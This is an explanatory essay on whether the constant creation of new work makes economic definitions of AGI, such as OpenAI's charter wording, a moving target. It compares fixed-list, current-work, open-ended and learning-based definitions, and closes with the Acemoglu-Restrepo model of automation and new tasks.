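# Whether the creation of new tasks undermines capability-based definitions of general AI

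## Tasks, jobs and the definitions of general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all kinds of cognitive or economic work. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one thing well. Writers have used the term AGI since 1997, and several large AI companies say they aim to build it, but they disagree on what would count as success. The best-known definition, which OpenAI published in 2018, compares AI with people at paid work. Critics reply that paid work changes when machines take over parts of it, so a definition based on work may have no fixed target. Whether this objection holds depends on what work consists of and which definitions rely on it.

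### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a unit of work that produces something of value. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does, and an occupation is a group of jobs similar enough to share a name. For example, a bank teller at a small branch counts cash, takes deposits, checks identity papers, explains fees, orders replacement cards and mentions the bank's mortgages to customers who seem likely to want one. Each of these is a task, and the teller's post at that branch is a job. "Bank teller" is an occupation, which a statistics office uses to count everyone in such posts.

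Machines usually take over tasks one at a time. A cash machine can dispense notes but cannot calm an angry customer. As banks installed cash machines, tellers kept their job title, but their tasks shifted from handling notes towards advice and selling. A list of occupations would not show this change. Jobs also gain new tasks, meaning tasks that did not exist, or that nobody paid for, at an earlier date. For example, a teller may now help customers who are locked out of a banking app, which nobody paid tellers to do in 1970.

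The teller example also shows that "most work" is ambiguous, because its meaning depends on whether one counts hours, tasks, value or whole jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teller works 40 hours a week, spending 24 on cash and deposits and 16 on seven other tasks. A machine that handles cash and deposits perfectly then does 60 percent of the teller's hours but only two of the nine tasks. If the bank earns its money mainly from the mortgages, the machine may account for much less than half of the value. It has also replaced no complete job, because it cannot do all of any teller's tasks.

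### Definitions that refer to work

The idea of general AI involved work from the start. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud, writing about military technology, described AI systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, according to an overview of definitions by the evaluation group METR.

Most later discussion starts from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step. "Outperform" sets the bar above parity, though OpenAI does not specify whether the humans are typical workers or the best ones. "Most" leaves open both the share and the unit of counting, as with the teller. "Economically valuable" ties the test to what people pay for, and OpenAI gives no date for drawing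 up the list of such work.

Read literally, the phrase also covers plumbing and nursing. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They credit the charter's wording with focusing on what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, and with offering a possible yardstick. But they object that some activities that call for intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no clear price. They also object that economic value seems to require deployment, so a system capable of valuable work could fail the test because the law or public opinion kept it out of use. They would rather define AGI by what a system could do if people let it. In discussing the charter, they do not consider that the list of valuable work might itself change.

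Other organisations have adapted the formula. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, uses "AGI" mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. This bar is slightly lower than the charter's, because matching human performance is enough, and the definition emphasises measurable task performance over autonomy. METR's working definition leaves out physical work but is otherwise more demanding. It requires AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

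Surveys of AI researchers use broader milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is the point at which machines outperform people at every task, and "full automation of labor" covers every occupation. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks. A milestone that covers every task requires no judgement about which tasks are valuable, but it still depends on what people do, because it includes each new task as soon as it appears.

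Some definitions use economic outcomes instead of tasks. METR lists one from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which is 10 percent growth in world output. This is easy to check but a poor guide to capability, because a very capable system would not raise output if its owner kept it off the market, and output can also grow for other reasons.

### Definitions that refer to ability

A different tradition starts from what minds can do. Morris and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who describes AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". The 2007 book that popularized the term, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, contains a similar idea, that such systems can learn to deal with problems that were unknown to them when they were built. The appearance of new work does not undermine either definition, because new work tests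 whether a system meets it.

Morris and colleagues built their own proposal on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Above a level 0 for systems without AI they set out five levels:

| Level | Name | Standard on most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
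| 2 | Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than everyone |

To count as general at any level, a system must meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Systems are compared with people who already have the relevant skill, so English writing is judged only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. They matched the charter definition to level 4, but it would sit about two levels lower if "outperform humans" meant outperforming the typical worker.

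These levels do not depend on price. But someone has to choose the tasks for the test, and Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value, including for their social or artistic worth. What people value in this broad sense also changes, though perhaps more slowly than what they pay for. The objection about new work therefore still partly applies to the levels, although the requirement to learn new skills weakens it.

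DeepMind's later framework is less tied to work than the 2023 levels. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They propose giving AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same unpublished tests for each faculty, then reporting what percentage of the people the system beats. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each. At most professional tasks, this sample is easier to beat than the skilled adults of the 2023 levels, but it is also easier to defend as a benchmark because nobody has to decide who counts as skilled. Burnell and colleagues treat economic effects separately and recommend predicting them with tests of systems in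 real use.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), by 33 researchers including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the AI critic Gary Marcus, departs most clearly from defining AGI by work. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. It takes its account of cognition from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The paper draws ten components from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the score, and 100 percent signifies AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored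 57 percent overall and zero on long-term memory storage, which covers learning new things and remembering them.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their subject is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They measure abilities that educated people commonly have, leave out specialised professional knowledge, and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore score 100 percent and be no use as a tax lawyer, while one that failed every hearing test could still do a great deal of office work. Changes in the economy barely affect their list of abilities, but the list is not wholly fixed, because general knowledge means whatever is familiar to most well-educated people, including current affairs.

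The objection that new work changes the target therefore applies directly to the charter definition, the versions that RAND and METR use, and the survey milestones. It barely applies to the cognitive profiles that Hendrycks and Burnell use. However, people who ask when AGI will arrive often want to know what will happen to jobs and wages, and a profile of cognitive abilities helps them only indirectly.

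### What has depended on the wording

For some years, money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft, a partner of OpenAI since 2019, held certain rights only until AGI was reached. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October of that year, it would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and remain the only cloud company to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, until then. OpenAI would declare AGI, and a panel of independent experts would verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The announcement did not define AGI for the panel. TechCrunch had reported in December 2024 that the two companies had a financial definition, which METR gives as $100 billion in profits.

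Six months later the companies removed the difficulty. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September 2026. According to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he said that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

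When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman was asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports this claim alongside a definition of AGI as "generally smarter than humans", a wording that also appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Unlike the charter's definition, this one doesn't mention work or value. One of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was absent from the launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. OpenAI could meet the "generally smarter than humans" definition while leaving open whether it has met the charter's.

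OpenAI's charter still attaches a promise to its definition of AGI. OpenAI undertakes to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and applying it requires a view on what counts as success.

Suppose an AI system can do most of the work that people were paid for in 2018, but people have since moved into paid work that the system cannot do, or cannot yet do. Is it general AI under the charter definition? If the answer changes each time people find new work, does the definition still describe something a system could achieve?

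## The argument that new work moves the target, and the replies

Several computer scientists have argued that the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" keeps changing its meaning. Julian Togelius made the case briefly in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024) and at more length in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Combined, their argument runs as follows:

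1. General AI is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
2. When machines take over a task, the task becomes cheap, and its share of the value of all work falls.
3. People who used to do the task move to work that machines do not do, including new tasks.
4. "Most economically valuable work" therefore covers a different set of tasks after each wave of automation.
5. Nobody can list the later tasks in advance, because people invent them in response to what machines can already do.
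6. So nobody can show that a system meets the definition for good.

Togelius writes that someone living a thousand years ago could barely have imagined management consultants or rheumatologists, and that copying texts by hand was once a job for highly trained monks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automation lowers the cost of a task and with it the task's value, so people turn to other tasks and the goalpost of AGI "will continually move further away".

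Togelius concludes from this argument that AGI is a useless concept and that people should name the particular abilities they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a large part of the economy is unlikely to be automated all at once. They accept that machines may one day do every task that people do today, but think human labour could still be worth paying for.

The argument depends partly on automated tasks losing their share of value, which happens only if customers do not respond to the lower price by buying much more. It also depends on people finding other work, which is a generalisation from the past. Its most important claim is that machines will not be able to do the new work. Togelius calls it "preposterous" to suppose that a technology would beat people at whatever work they came up with in response to it. This view makes sense if people who lose tasks to a machine look for things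 the machine does badly, because new work is then far from a random sample of possible work.

Even so, machines can do most valuable work while the list of such work changes every year, provided the automation lag is short. This lag is the time between a task's appearance and the date when machines can do it at competitive cost. The target moves further away only if new tasks that machines cannot do appear faster than machines become able to do them.

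Sarma and colleagues note that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify. It therefore also leaves open the date of the task list, and people have handled this in four ways.

### The fixed-list definition

Under a fixed-list definition, general AI is a system that can do a stated share of the tasks that were valuable on a stated date. Togelius, who sets out the economic definition in its best form in order to attack it, describes a system that can do 90 percent of economically important tasks, excluding those that require handling physical objects. It would need little instruction, perhaps a prompt or a single example, and would match an average professional on speed, cost and quality. Limiting the tasks to those that were economically important in January 2025 makes this a fixed-list definition.

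Such a list is testable, at least in principle, because someone can write it down, draw a sample from it and compare the system with professionals. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) reports that forecasters already use a dated version. Their threshold is met when it is feasible to automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have done it. By contrast, Aguilera Briones finds no rule in OpenAI's charter for reinterpreting its list of occupations as time passes.

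Togelius objects that AGI would then "mean something else next year", and that this is too short-lived for so prominent a concept. But the meaning changes only if people keep changing the date. A definition that names January 2025 will mean the same thing in 2040, though by then people may no longer care about it. Statistics offices handle a similar problem with price indices by tracking a basket of goods from a stated year and publishing each revision. Togelius also gives no evidence that a list becomes outdated in a year. His examples of changed work span 45 years, 200 years or more.

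He has a better point about what a high score would prove. He says that the economic definition, read literally, implies that civilisation has reached AGI several times, because machines now do most of what people in earlier centuries did for a living. But this counts all machines together. No single machine did most of the work of 1800, and a spellchecker or a printing press would fail his own requirement that one system learn its tasks from a prompt or an example. The difficulty returns if "system" can mean a collection of programs, as it can in the family of economic definitions that Aguilera Briones describes. A developer could then write a separate program for each task on the list, and the collection would pass but be no help with any task not on the list.

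The list is also specific to a place and a period. Togelius imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, along with a computer and a large battery. It could not milk cows or bring in the harvest, and the economy of the time could support only a few advisers. A system can therefore do most of the work of one century but very little of the work of an earlier or later one.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, defends fixed lists against this argument. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could do none of the tasks those workers moved to, because the machines lack people's general cognitive skills. An AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting", meaning without merely adapting to the test, would probably have many of those skills and could automate new jobs as they arose. On this view, success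 on a fixed list is evidence of broader ability.

The reply is plausible for a system that can do every task on the list, but much weaker for one that can do 90 percent, because the tasks it fails may have something in common. For example, if the system fails every task that requires winning a client's trust, and people move into work that depends on trust, its score of 90 percent is a poor predictor of how well it would do the new work.

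### The current-work definition

A current-work definition asks what share of valuable work AI can do after the economy has adjusted to it. The result can be very different. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers spend 100 units on work today and an AI system can do 90 units of it. A fixed list with today's date gives the system 90 percent. Competition then cuts the price of the automated work to a sixth and customers buy twice as much, so they now spend 30 units on it. They still spend 10 units on the old tasks that the system cannot do. They spend the remaining 60 on new tasks. The system's share of current work depends on how many of the new tasks it can do:

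| New tasks the system can do | Its share of the value of work | More than half? | At least 90 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | No | No |
| Half | 60% | Yes | No |
| All | 90% | Yes | Yes |

If the system can do none of the new tasks, its share falls from 90 percent to 30 percent, even though it has lost no ability. To account for most of the new economy, it must be able to do more than a third of the new work. Its output doubles even as its share falls, because customers buy twice as much of the automated work. At the old prices, that output would have cost 180 units, almost twice total spending before.

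English farming went through a similar change, and two commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what it implies. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), the user ParrotRobot points out that more than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and that far fewer do now. ParrotRobot argues that it would make no sense to say that farm machines "can outperform humans at most economically valuable work", since they clearly do not produce half of today's economic value. ParrotRobot therefore thinks the charter most naturally means that AI could still do more than half of valuable work after the economy had adjusted, in which case wages would make up far less than half of national income.

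Another user, robo, prefers to measure value before the adjustment. Suppose someone in 1800 tried to learn how much mechanised farming will matter by asking people in 2025 what share of the economy it accounts for. The answer would be tiny, as it would be for top hats, and the person would conclude that neither will be important. robo also worries about a world in which AI can do any remote job for almost nothing while human hands are still scarce. Most spending might then go to manual work, and AI would not count as general under the current-work definition.

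ParrotRobot replied that people in such a world would not say "we have AGI", since AI obviously could not do most of what they did all day. ParrotRobot added that ordinary software might automate half of today's tasks over 50 years, which would count as the arrival of AGI under the fixed list even though nobody living through it would have noticed.

robo's example is the stronger one, because it exposes a bias in the measure. Prices tend to fall furthest where machines do best, so the current-work definition gives the least credit for the most complete successes. ParrotRobot's answer also shifts from the value of all work to the work that people still do. People who work for pay are mostly doing things that machines cannot do as cheaply, so by that standard AI would score close to zero in any economy, however capable it was.

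The current-work definition is useful for estimating how much an economy will depend on human labour in 2040, and a list of tasks from 2025 is not enough for that. But it is a poor test of a system. Nobody can calculate the score until the new tasks exist and prices have settled, and a system that passes one year can fail a few years later because people have created more tasks.

### The open-ended definition

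An open-ended definition avoids the need to choose a date by requiring general AI to do today's tasks and every task that becomes valuable later. Economists sometimes assume AI of this kind. For example, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supposes that AGI makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work with computing power, and then derives the effects on wages and growth. An economic model can start from that assumption, but a laboratory can't rely on it to determine whether its own system qualifies.

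Togelius calls this version "untestable" because nobody knows which tasks will matter in the future, so people would have to wait through decades of social change to find out whether a system was good enough. He writes that Jesus might have been a capable carpenter but could not have known that the world would one day need software engineers, or that humans could do such work. Since people keep discovering new things they can do, the definition grows until it covers everything a human could possibly do, and nobody knows what that includes.

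"Untestable" is slightly too strong, because a single valuable new task that the system could not do would refute the claim. But the claim can never be confirmed, since another new task may always appear. The same is true of many scientific generalisations, which people accept because the evidence accumulates and because they have some reason to expect the pattern to continue. Success on current tasks provides such a reason only if it comes from an ability that would also work on future ones.

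The open-ended definition is also very strict. In the example above, even the system that can do all of the new tasks fails, because there is still a tenth of the work it cannot do. No single person would pass either, but people can collectively learn new work when it appears, which suggests a different criterion.

### The learning definition

The learning definition counts a system as general AI if it can learn a new task at least as fast, as well and as cheaply as a person. Its roots go back to Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, with what he called the employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo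 habilis* reproduces his sample of job titles, which includes dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He would reply by asking what else human-level AI could mean, given that humans do all of those jobs. His lecture slides from 2008 still presented the employment test alongside the Turing test.

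The employment test scores a machine against a fixed list of jobs, which goes out of date like any other such list. But Nilsson also argued that the machines passing it should be "general-purpose, educable systems" rather than separate programs for each job, as quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). These systems would start with limited built-in abilities and could learn "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform". Adams and colleagues adopted this goal and required that new tasks should not force anyone to reprogram the system. Their counterexample was Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to rewrite much of it to move it into insurance, which Adams and colleagues compare to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

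The learning definition makes Nilsson's educability the criterion. A collection of programs, one for each job, could do well on the employment test but completely fail to meet the learning definition.

#### Kohler's reply

Kevin Kohler's *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* gives the best reply to the moving-target argument. Kohler accepts that people displaced by machines have moved into new work in the past, but he thinks they could keep doing so because they were better than machines at learning new tasks. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the use of existing knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. Kohler thinks the language models of the time had a great deal of crystallized intelligence but only a modest amount of fluid intelligence. They needed large amounts of data about a task, and people doing new work would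 create that data.

Kohler then asks what would happen if an AI cost no more than human labour and could learn new tasks at least as quickly and as well as people. The automation lag would fall to zero, so machines could take over new tasks as fast as people created them. People could still invent new kinds of work, but doing so would not let them escape automation. Togelius thinks it preposterous that a machine should be good at work that people devised because the machine was bad at it. Kohler replies that the machine would be bad at the work only until it learned it, which would take no longer than it takes a person.

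The lag does not have to be zero for a system to do most current work. Suppose new tasks make up 2 percent of the value of work each year and replace older ones evenly, and machines can do every task older than the lag. Machines can then do about 82 percent of current work with a lag of ten years, and about 55 percent with a lag of 30 years. A 90 percent threshold, like the one Togelius uses, would require a lag of no more than about five years. The 2 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that machines eventually learn everything, which is the point in dispute. But it shows that the target could keep moving forever and machines could still meet it.

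A commenter on Kohler's post raised an exception for work that people value because a human does it, such as companionship, competitive sport and religious ministry. A machine would not get the job of hearing confession just because it had learned to do it in an afternoon. Kohler agreed, but doubted that everyone could move into such work. How much this exception matters to the definition depends on how much people would spend on such work if machines did everything else cheaply.

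#### What counts as learning

Kohler's condition covers speed, quality and cost, and a system could meet one part without the others. The meaning of "learn" is also unsettled. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats this as the main weakness of definitions based on whether a system can learn to do something. It is unclear whether following instructions in a prompt counts as learning. A system might also appear to learn a task when its original training was so broad that it already included something similar.

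An example from Narayanan and Kapoor shows why the difference has economic consequences. A coding system has to use a software library released after its training ended. With enough documentation, it eventually succeeds. But unless its developers retrain it, it retains nothing from the experience, and the next user has to provide the same help again. An employee who needed the same briefing every morning would be expensive. Whether the system meets Kohler's condition on cost therefore depends on how much the repeated help costs, or on whether someone can save and reuse it.

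People also learn in more than one way. Burnell and colleagues say an AGI should be capable of several kinds of learning, including forming concepts, learning from the consequences of actions and learning by watching others. A trainee nurse or bank teller uses all of these in the first month. A system that learned only from written instructions could pick up some new work as quickly as a person and other work much more slowly.

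#### How to test it

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a test in which a judge designs a task lasting several days, to be done on a computer with a browser and video-call software. It might start with training as a call-centre operator, followed by real calls with continuing feedback. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional given the same task. Neither knows the content in advance because, Ng argues, developers end up tuning their systems to any published set of questions.

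The test fits the learning definition well. Because the judge can choose any job, a collection of programs for known jobs is likely to fail, and the training period limits how long the system has to learn. The test does not measure cost, which Kohler's condition requires. One judge's choice is also a small sample, so a fair verdict would need many judges, and they should look for work the system will do badly because displaced workers may do the same. If they do, a test of randomly chosen unfamiliar tasks will overestimate how well the system will do on the tasks people actually create.

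Tests of learning can also change over time. Aguilera Briones describes the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet and others use to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The makers replaced the first version with a harder one after systems began to beat it by using large amounts of computing power. They did so openly and with good reason, but scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

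#### Whether it escapes the argument

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) bears on whether the learning definition solves the problem. It argues that generality exists only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that weights those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget. A system can therefore be general under one set of weights and not under another. The proof considers a system that does one task well and another badly. That system is general if all the weight is on the first task, but not if all of it is on the second. In work, customers set the weights by what they pay for, so new tasks change the distribution.

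Majumdar goes further and says that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can destroy generality. His proof covers only changes larger than the share of failures the definition allows, so it does not support this claim in general. Let *f* be the share of work the system fails at now and *d* the share it is allowed to fail at. If a share *s* of the weight moves evenly from existing tasks to a task the system cannot do, the system fails at *f*(1 − *s*) + *s* of the total, which exceeds *d* only when *s* is greater than (*d* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). For the system that can do 90 of today's 100 units, *f* is 0.1. If the definition requires only half of all work, about 44 percent of the weight must move before the system fails. If it requires 90 percent, any movement is enough. So the moving-target argument is much more damaging to high thresholds, such as the one Togelius chose, than to the charter's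 "most".

Majumdar also applies his point to learning. Averaged over every possible problem, all learning methods do equally well, so a method that is good at some problems must be worse at others. He concludes that "general learning" has no meaning until someone says which tasks it covers. But new work is already a restricted set, because people can move into a new task only if they can learn it, and they would not stay in it for long if learning it took 30 years. A system that could learn everything ordinary adults can learn would cover the relevant work, even if it did very badly on most mathematically possible problems.

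Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to give up the term AGI. They class OpenAI's definition as "not assessable" because an evaluator would have to test against "an ever growing set of tasks". They would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, which they consider a clear metric.

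Learning time is a clear measure for one task at a time. To combine many learning times into one score, someone must decide which tasks to include and how much weight each gets. A system might learn a board game in an hour but take a year to learn to schedule hospital staff. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility". They do not define the word, but suggest that economic value or social agreement might serve. If utility means economic value, the list of tasks again changes with the economy.

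The learning definition therefore still has a moving target, because, like the open-ended definition, it covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. But researchers can gather evidence now about how a system will handle future tasks, by testing it on tasks that are new to it, though not to the world. Employers rely on the same inference when they hire graduates for careers in which much of the work does not exist yet. For AI, the inference is as good as the match between the unfamiliar tasks in the test and the work that people later turn to.

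### Whether it describes a system or the world

Narayanan and Kapoor have another objection to the charter's definition, which would apply even if nobody ever invented a new task. In their newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they say that outperforming humans at most valuable work is "a property of the state of the world". They therefore consider it a category error to test an isolated system in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows AI systems to run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, so AI cannot do the job regardless of its abilities. They see similar obstacles in almost every occupation. Nobody will know what AI can do at work, they argue, until organisations have adopted it widely, so people can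 recognise AGI only in retrospect.

Aguilera Briones makes a milder version of this complaint. A machine can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, even if it thinks nothing like them, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody is paid. He concludes that the economic definition combines a claim about ability with the economics of deployment, so it may suit forecasts of effects on jobs but does not directly measure cognition.

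The medical example confuses ability with permission. A foreign surgeon without a licence isn't allowed to operate, but that doesn't mean she lacks the skill. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction earlier in the essay, where they call capability an intrinsic property of an AI system and say that the system's power depends on the environment people put it in. By their own account, a system that could do medical research if people let it has the capability to do so.

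Their practical point is harder to answer. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and errors at work can have far worse consequences than errors in a test. A laboratory imitation of a job will leave some of this out. But firms face the same difficulty with new recruits, and deal with it by offering trial periods. A hospital or an accounting firm can try out an AI system in one department and learn a good deal long before the rest of the economy has adopted it.

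The objection is strongest against the current-work definition. The system in the example above fell from 90 percent to 30 percent because customers changed what they bought, which is a change in the economy rather than in the system. The objection has little force against definitions such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who test mental abilities and leave economic measurement to others.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon. Its explosion left no doubt that the builders had succeeded, and its effects were immediate. They argue that no level of AI capability stands out in this way, and that the economic effects will take decades because firms must develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

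They are right that nothing special happens at the threshold. In the example, a system that can do 30 percent of the new tasks accounts for 48 percent of current work, and one that can do 35 percent accounts for 51 percent. Workers would hardly notice the difference, though only the second system would count as general AI. Even so, people might be able to recognise general AI at the time, not only in retrospect. If a system learned unfamiliar jobs as quickly and cheaply as people do, tests like Ng's could show this before most firms had changed anything. A government deciding how much to spend on retraining would have good reason to act on the result.

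## Economic models in which people move to new tasks

The moving-target argument depends on how fast people create new tasks and how fast machines become able to do them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of these two processes in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) to explain how employment could survive repeated waves of automation. In their model, it can survive indefinitely, even after machines have learned to do every task that existed at the start.

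### How the model works

The model places tasks on a line, from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. At any time the economy uses only the tasks between *N* − 1 and *N*, where *N* is the newest task, so the total quantity of tasks in use is always 1. Machines can do every task up to a point *I*, and only people can do the tasks between *I* and *N*.

Two kinds of invention move these points. Automation raises *I*, so machines take over the oldest tasks that people were still doing, a loss economists call displacement. The invention of a new task raises *N*, and the oldest task drops out, much as a better version of a service replaces an earlier one. People do the new task at first, a gain economists call reinstatement. For example, cash machines took over counting notes from bank tellers, and banking apps created the work of helping customers who are locked out.

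In the simplest version of the model, customers spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do, *N* − *I*. With *N* = 1 and *I* = 0.4, workers earn 60 percent of income and the owners of machines earn 40 percent. In the fuller version, customers may spend more or less on a task when it gets cheaper, so labour's share also depends on the relative cost of people and machines. But it still depends far more on *N* − *I* than on the value of either *N* or *I* alone.

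Wages equal labour's share multiplied by output per worker, and automation lowers labour's share while raising output. If *I* rises from 0.40 to 0.41, labour's share falls from 60 to 59 percent, a drop of about 1.7 percent. Output rises because the machines are cheaper than the workers they replace. If the machines cost half as much, output rises by about 0.7 percent and wages fall by 1 percent. Wages rise only if the machines cost less than about a fifth as much as the workers. These figures hold the number of machines fixed. As firms build more machines, wages recover, but in the simplest version of the model labour's share stays at 59 percent. Raising *N* by the same amount increases both labour's share and output, so wages rise.

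### The assumption about new tasks

People keep finding work in the model because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that labour has a comparative advantage in newer tasks. They assume that a machine is equally productive at every task it can do, while workers are more productive at newer tasks.

An example with invented prices shows why the model depends on workers being more productive in new tasks. A machine costs $10 an hour and produces one unit an hour of any task it can do. A worker costs $20 an hour and produces one unit an hour of an old task but four of the newest one. The firm automates the old task because a unit costs $10 from a machine and $20 from a worker. A unit of the new task costs $5 from a worker, so replacing the old task with the new one saves money, which gives someone a reason to invent it. If the worker produced only one unit an hour of the new task, each unit would cost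 $20, and firms would keep using machines for the old task.

The model assumes people's advantage in new tasks rather than deriving it. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the advantage plausible because new tasks tend to be more complex, and they contrast people with horses, which had no advantage in new work when engines arrived. The model also assumes that machines cannot do a new task when it first appears, because someone has to invent a way to automate it, and this takes time.

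### The share of tasks that machines can do

Suppose that *N* and *I* both advance by 0.02 a year, starting from *N* = 1 and *I* = 0.4. After 50 years, *N* = 2 and *I* = 1.4. The speed is invented, but the shares at those values would be the same however long it took to reach them.

| Year | *N* | *I* | Share of the original tasks that machines can do | Share of current tasks that machines can do |
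|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 90% | 40% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 40% |

By year 50 the economy uses the tasks from 1 to 2, and machines can do 40 percent of them, those from 1 to 1.4. Machines can also do all the original tasks, from 0 to 1, but the economy no longer uses them.

The 100 percent is the machines' score under the fixed-list definition dated to year 0. They passed Togelius's threshold of 90 percent in year 25 without any change in labour's share. The 40 percent is their score under the current-work definition, and by that standard they have made no progress in half a century. They fail the open-ended definition in every row, because there are always tasks beyond *I*. They also fail the learning definition, because people do each new task as soon as it appears, while machines can do it only after this economy's automation lag of 30 years.

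Each task lasts 50 years here, with people doing it for the first 30 and machines for the last 20. If machines took over sooner, they would do more than 40 percent of tasks, but the set of tasks would change just as fast.

These scores cover all machines together, as Togelius's comparison with earlier centuries does, so a high score would not show that any single system was general AI.

### Why automation can correct itself

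So far, the speeds at which *N* and *I* move have been set by assumption. In the full model, inventors work on either automation or new tasks, depending on which is more profitable. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which affects their choice.

In the invented example, automating the old task saves $10 a unit, and replacing it with the new task, once machines do it, saves a further $5. If a burst of automation pushes the wage down from $20 to $15, the next firm to automate a similar task saves only $5. The new task now costs $3.75 a unit instead of $5, so creating it saves $6.25. Inventors, who used to earn more from automation, now earn more from new tasks, so *N* speeds up relative to *I* and labour's share recovers. If too many new tasks are created, wages rise and automation becomes more attractive again. The economy can therefore settle into a steady state in which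 both kinds of invention continue and labour's share is constant.

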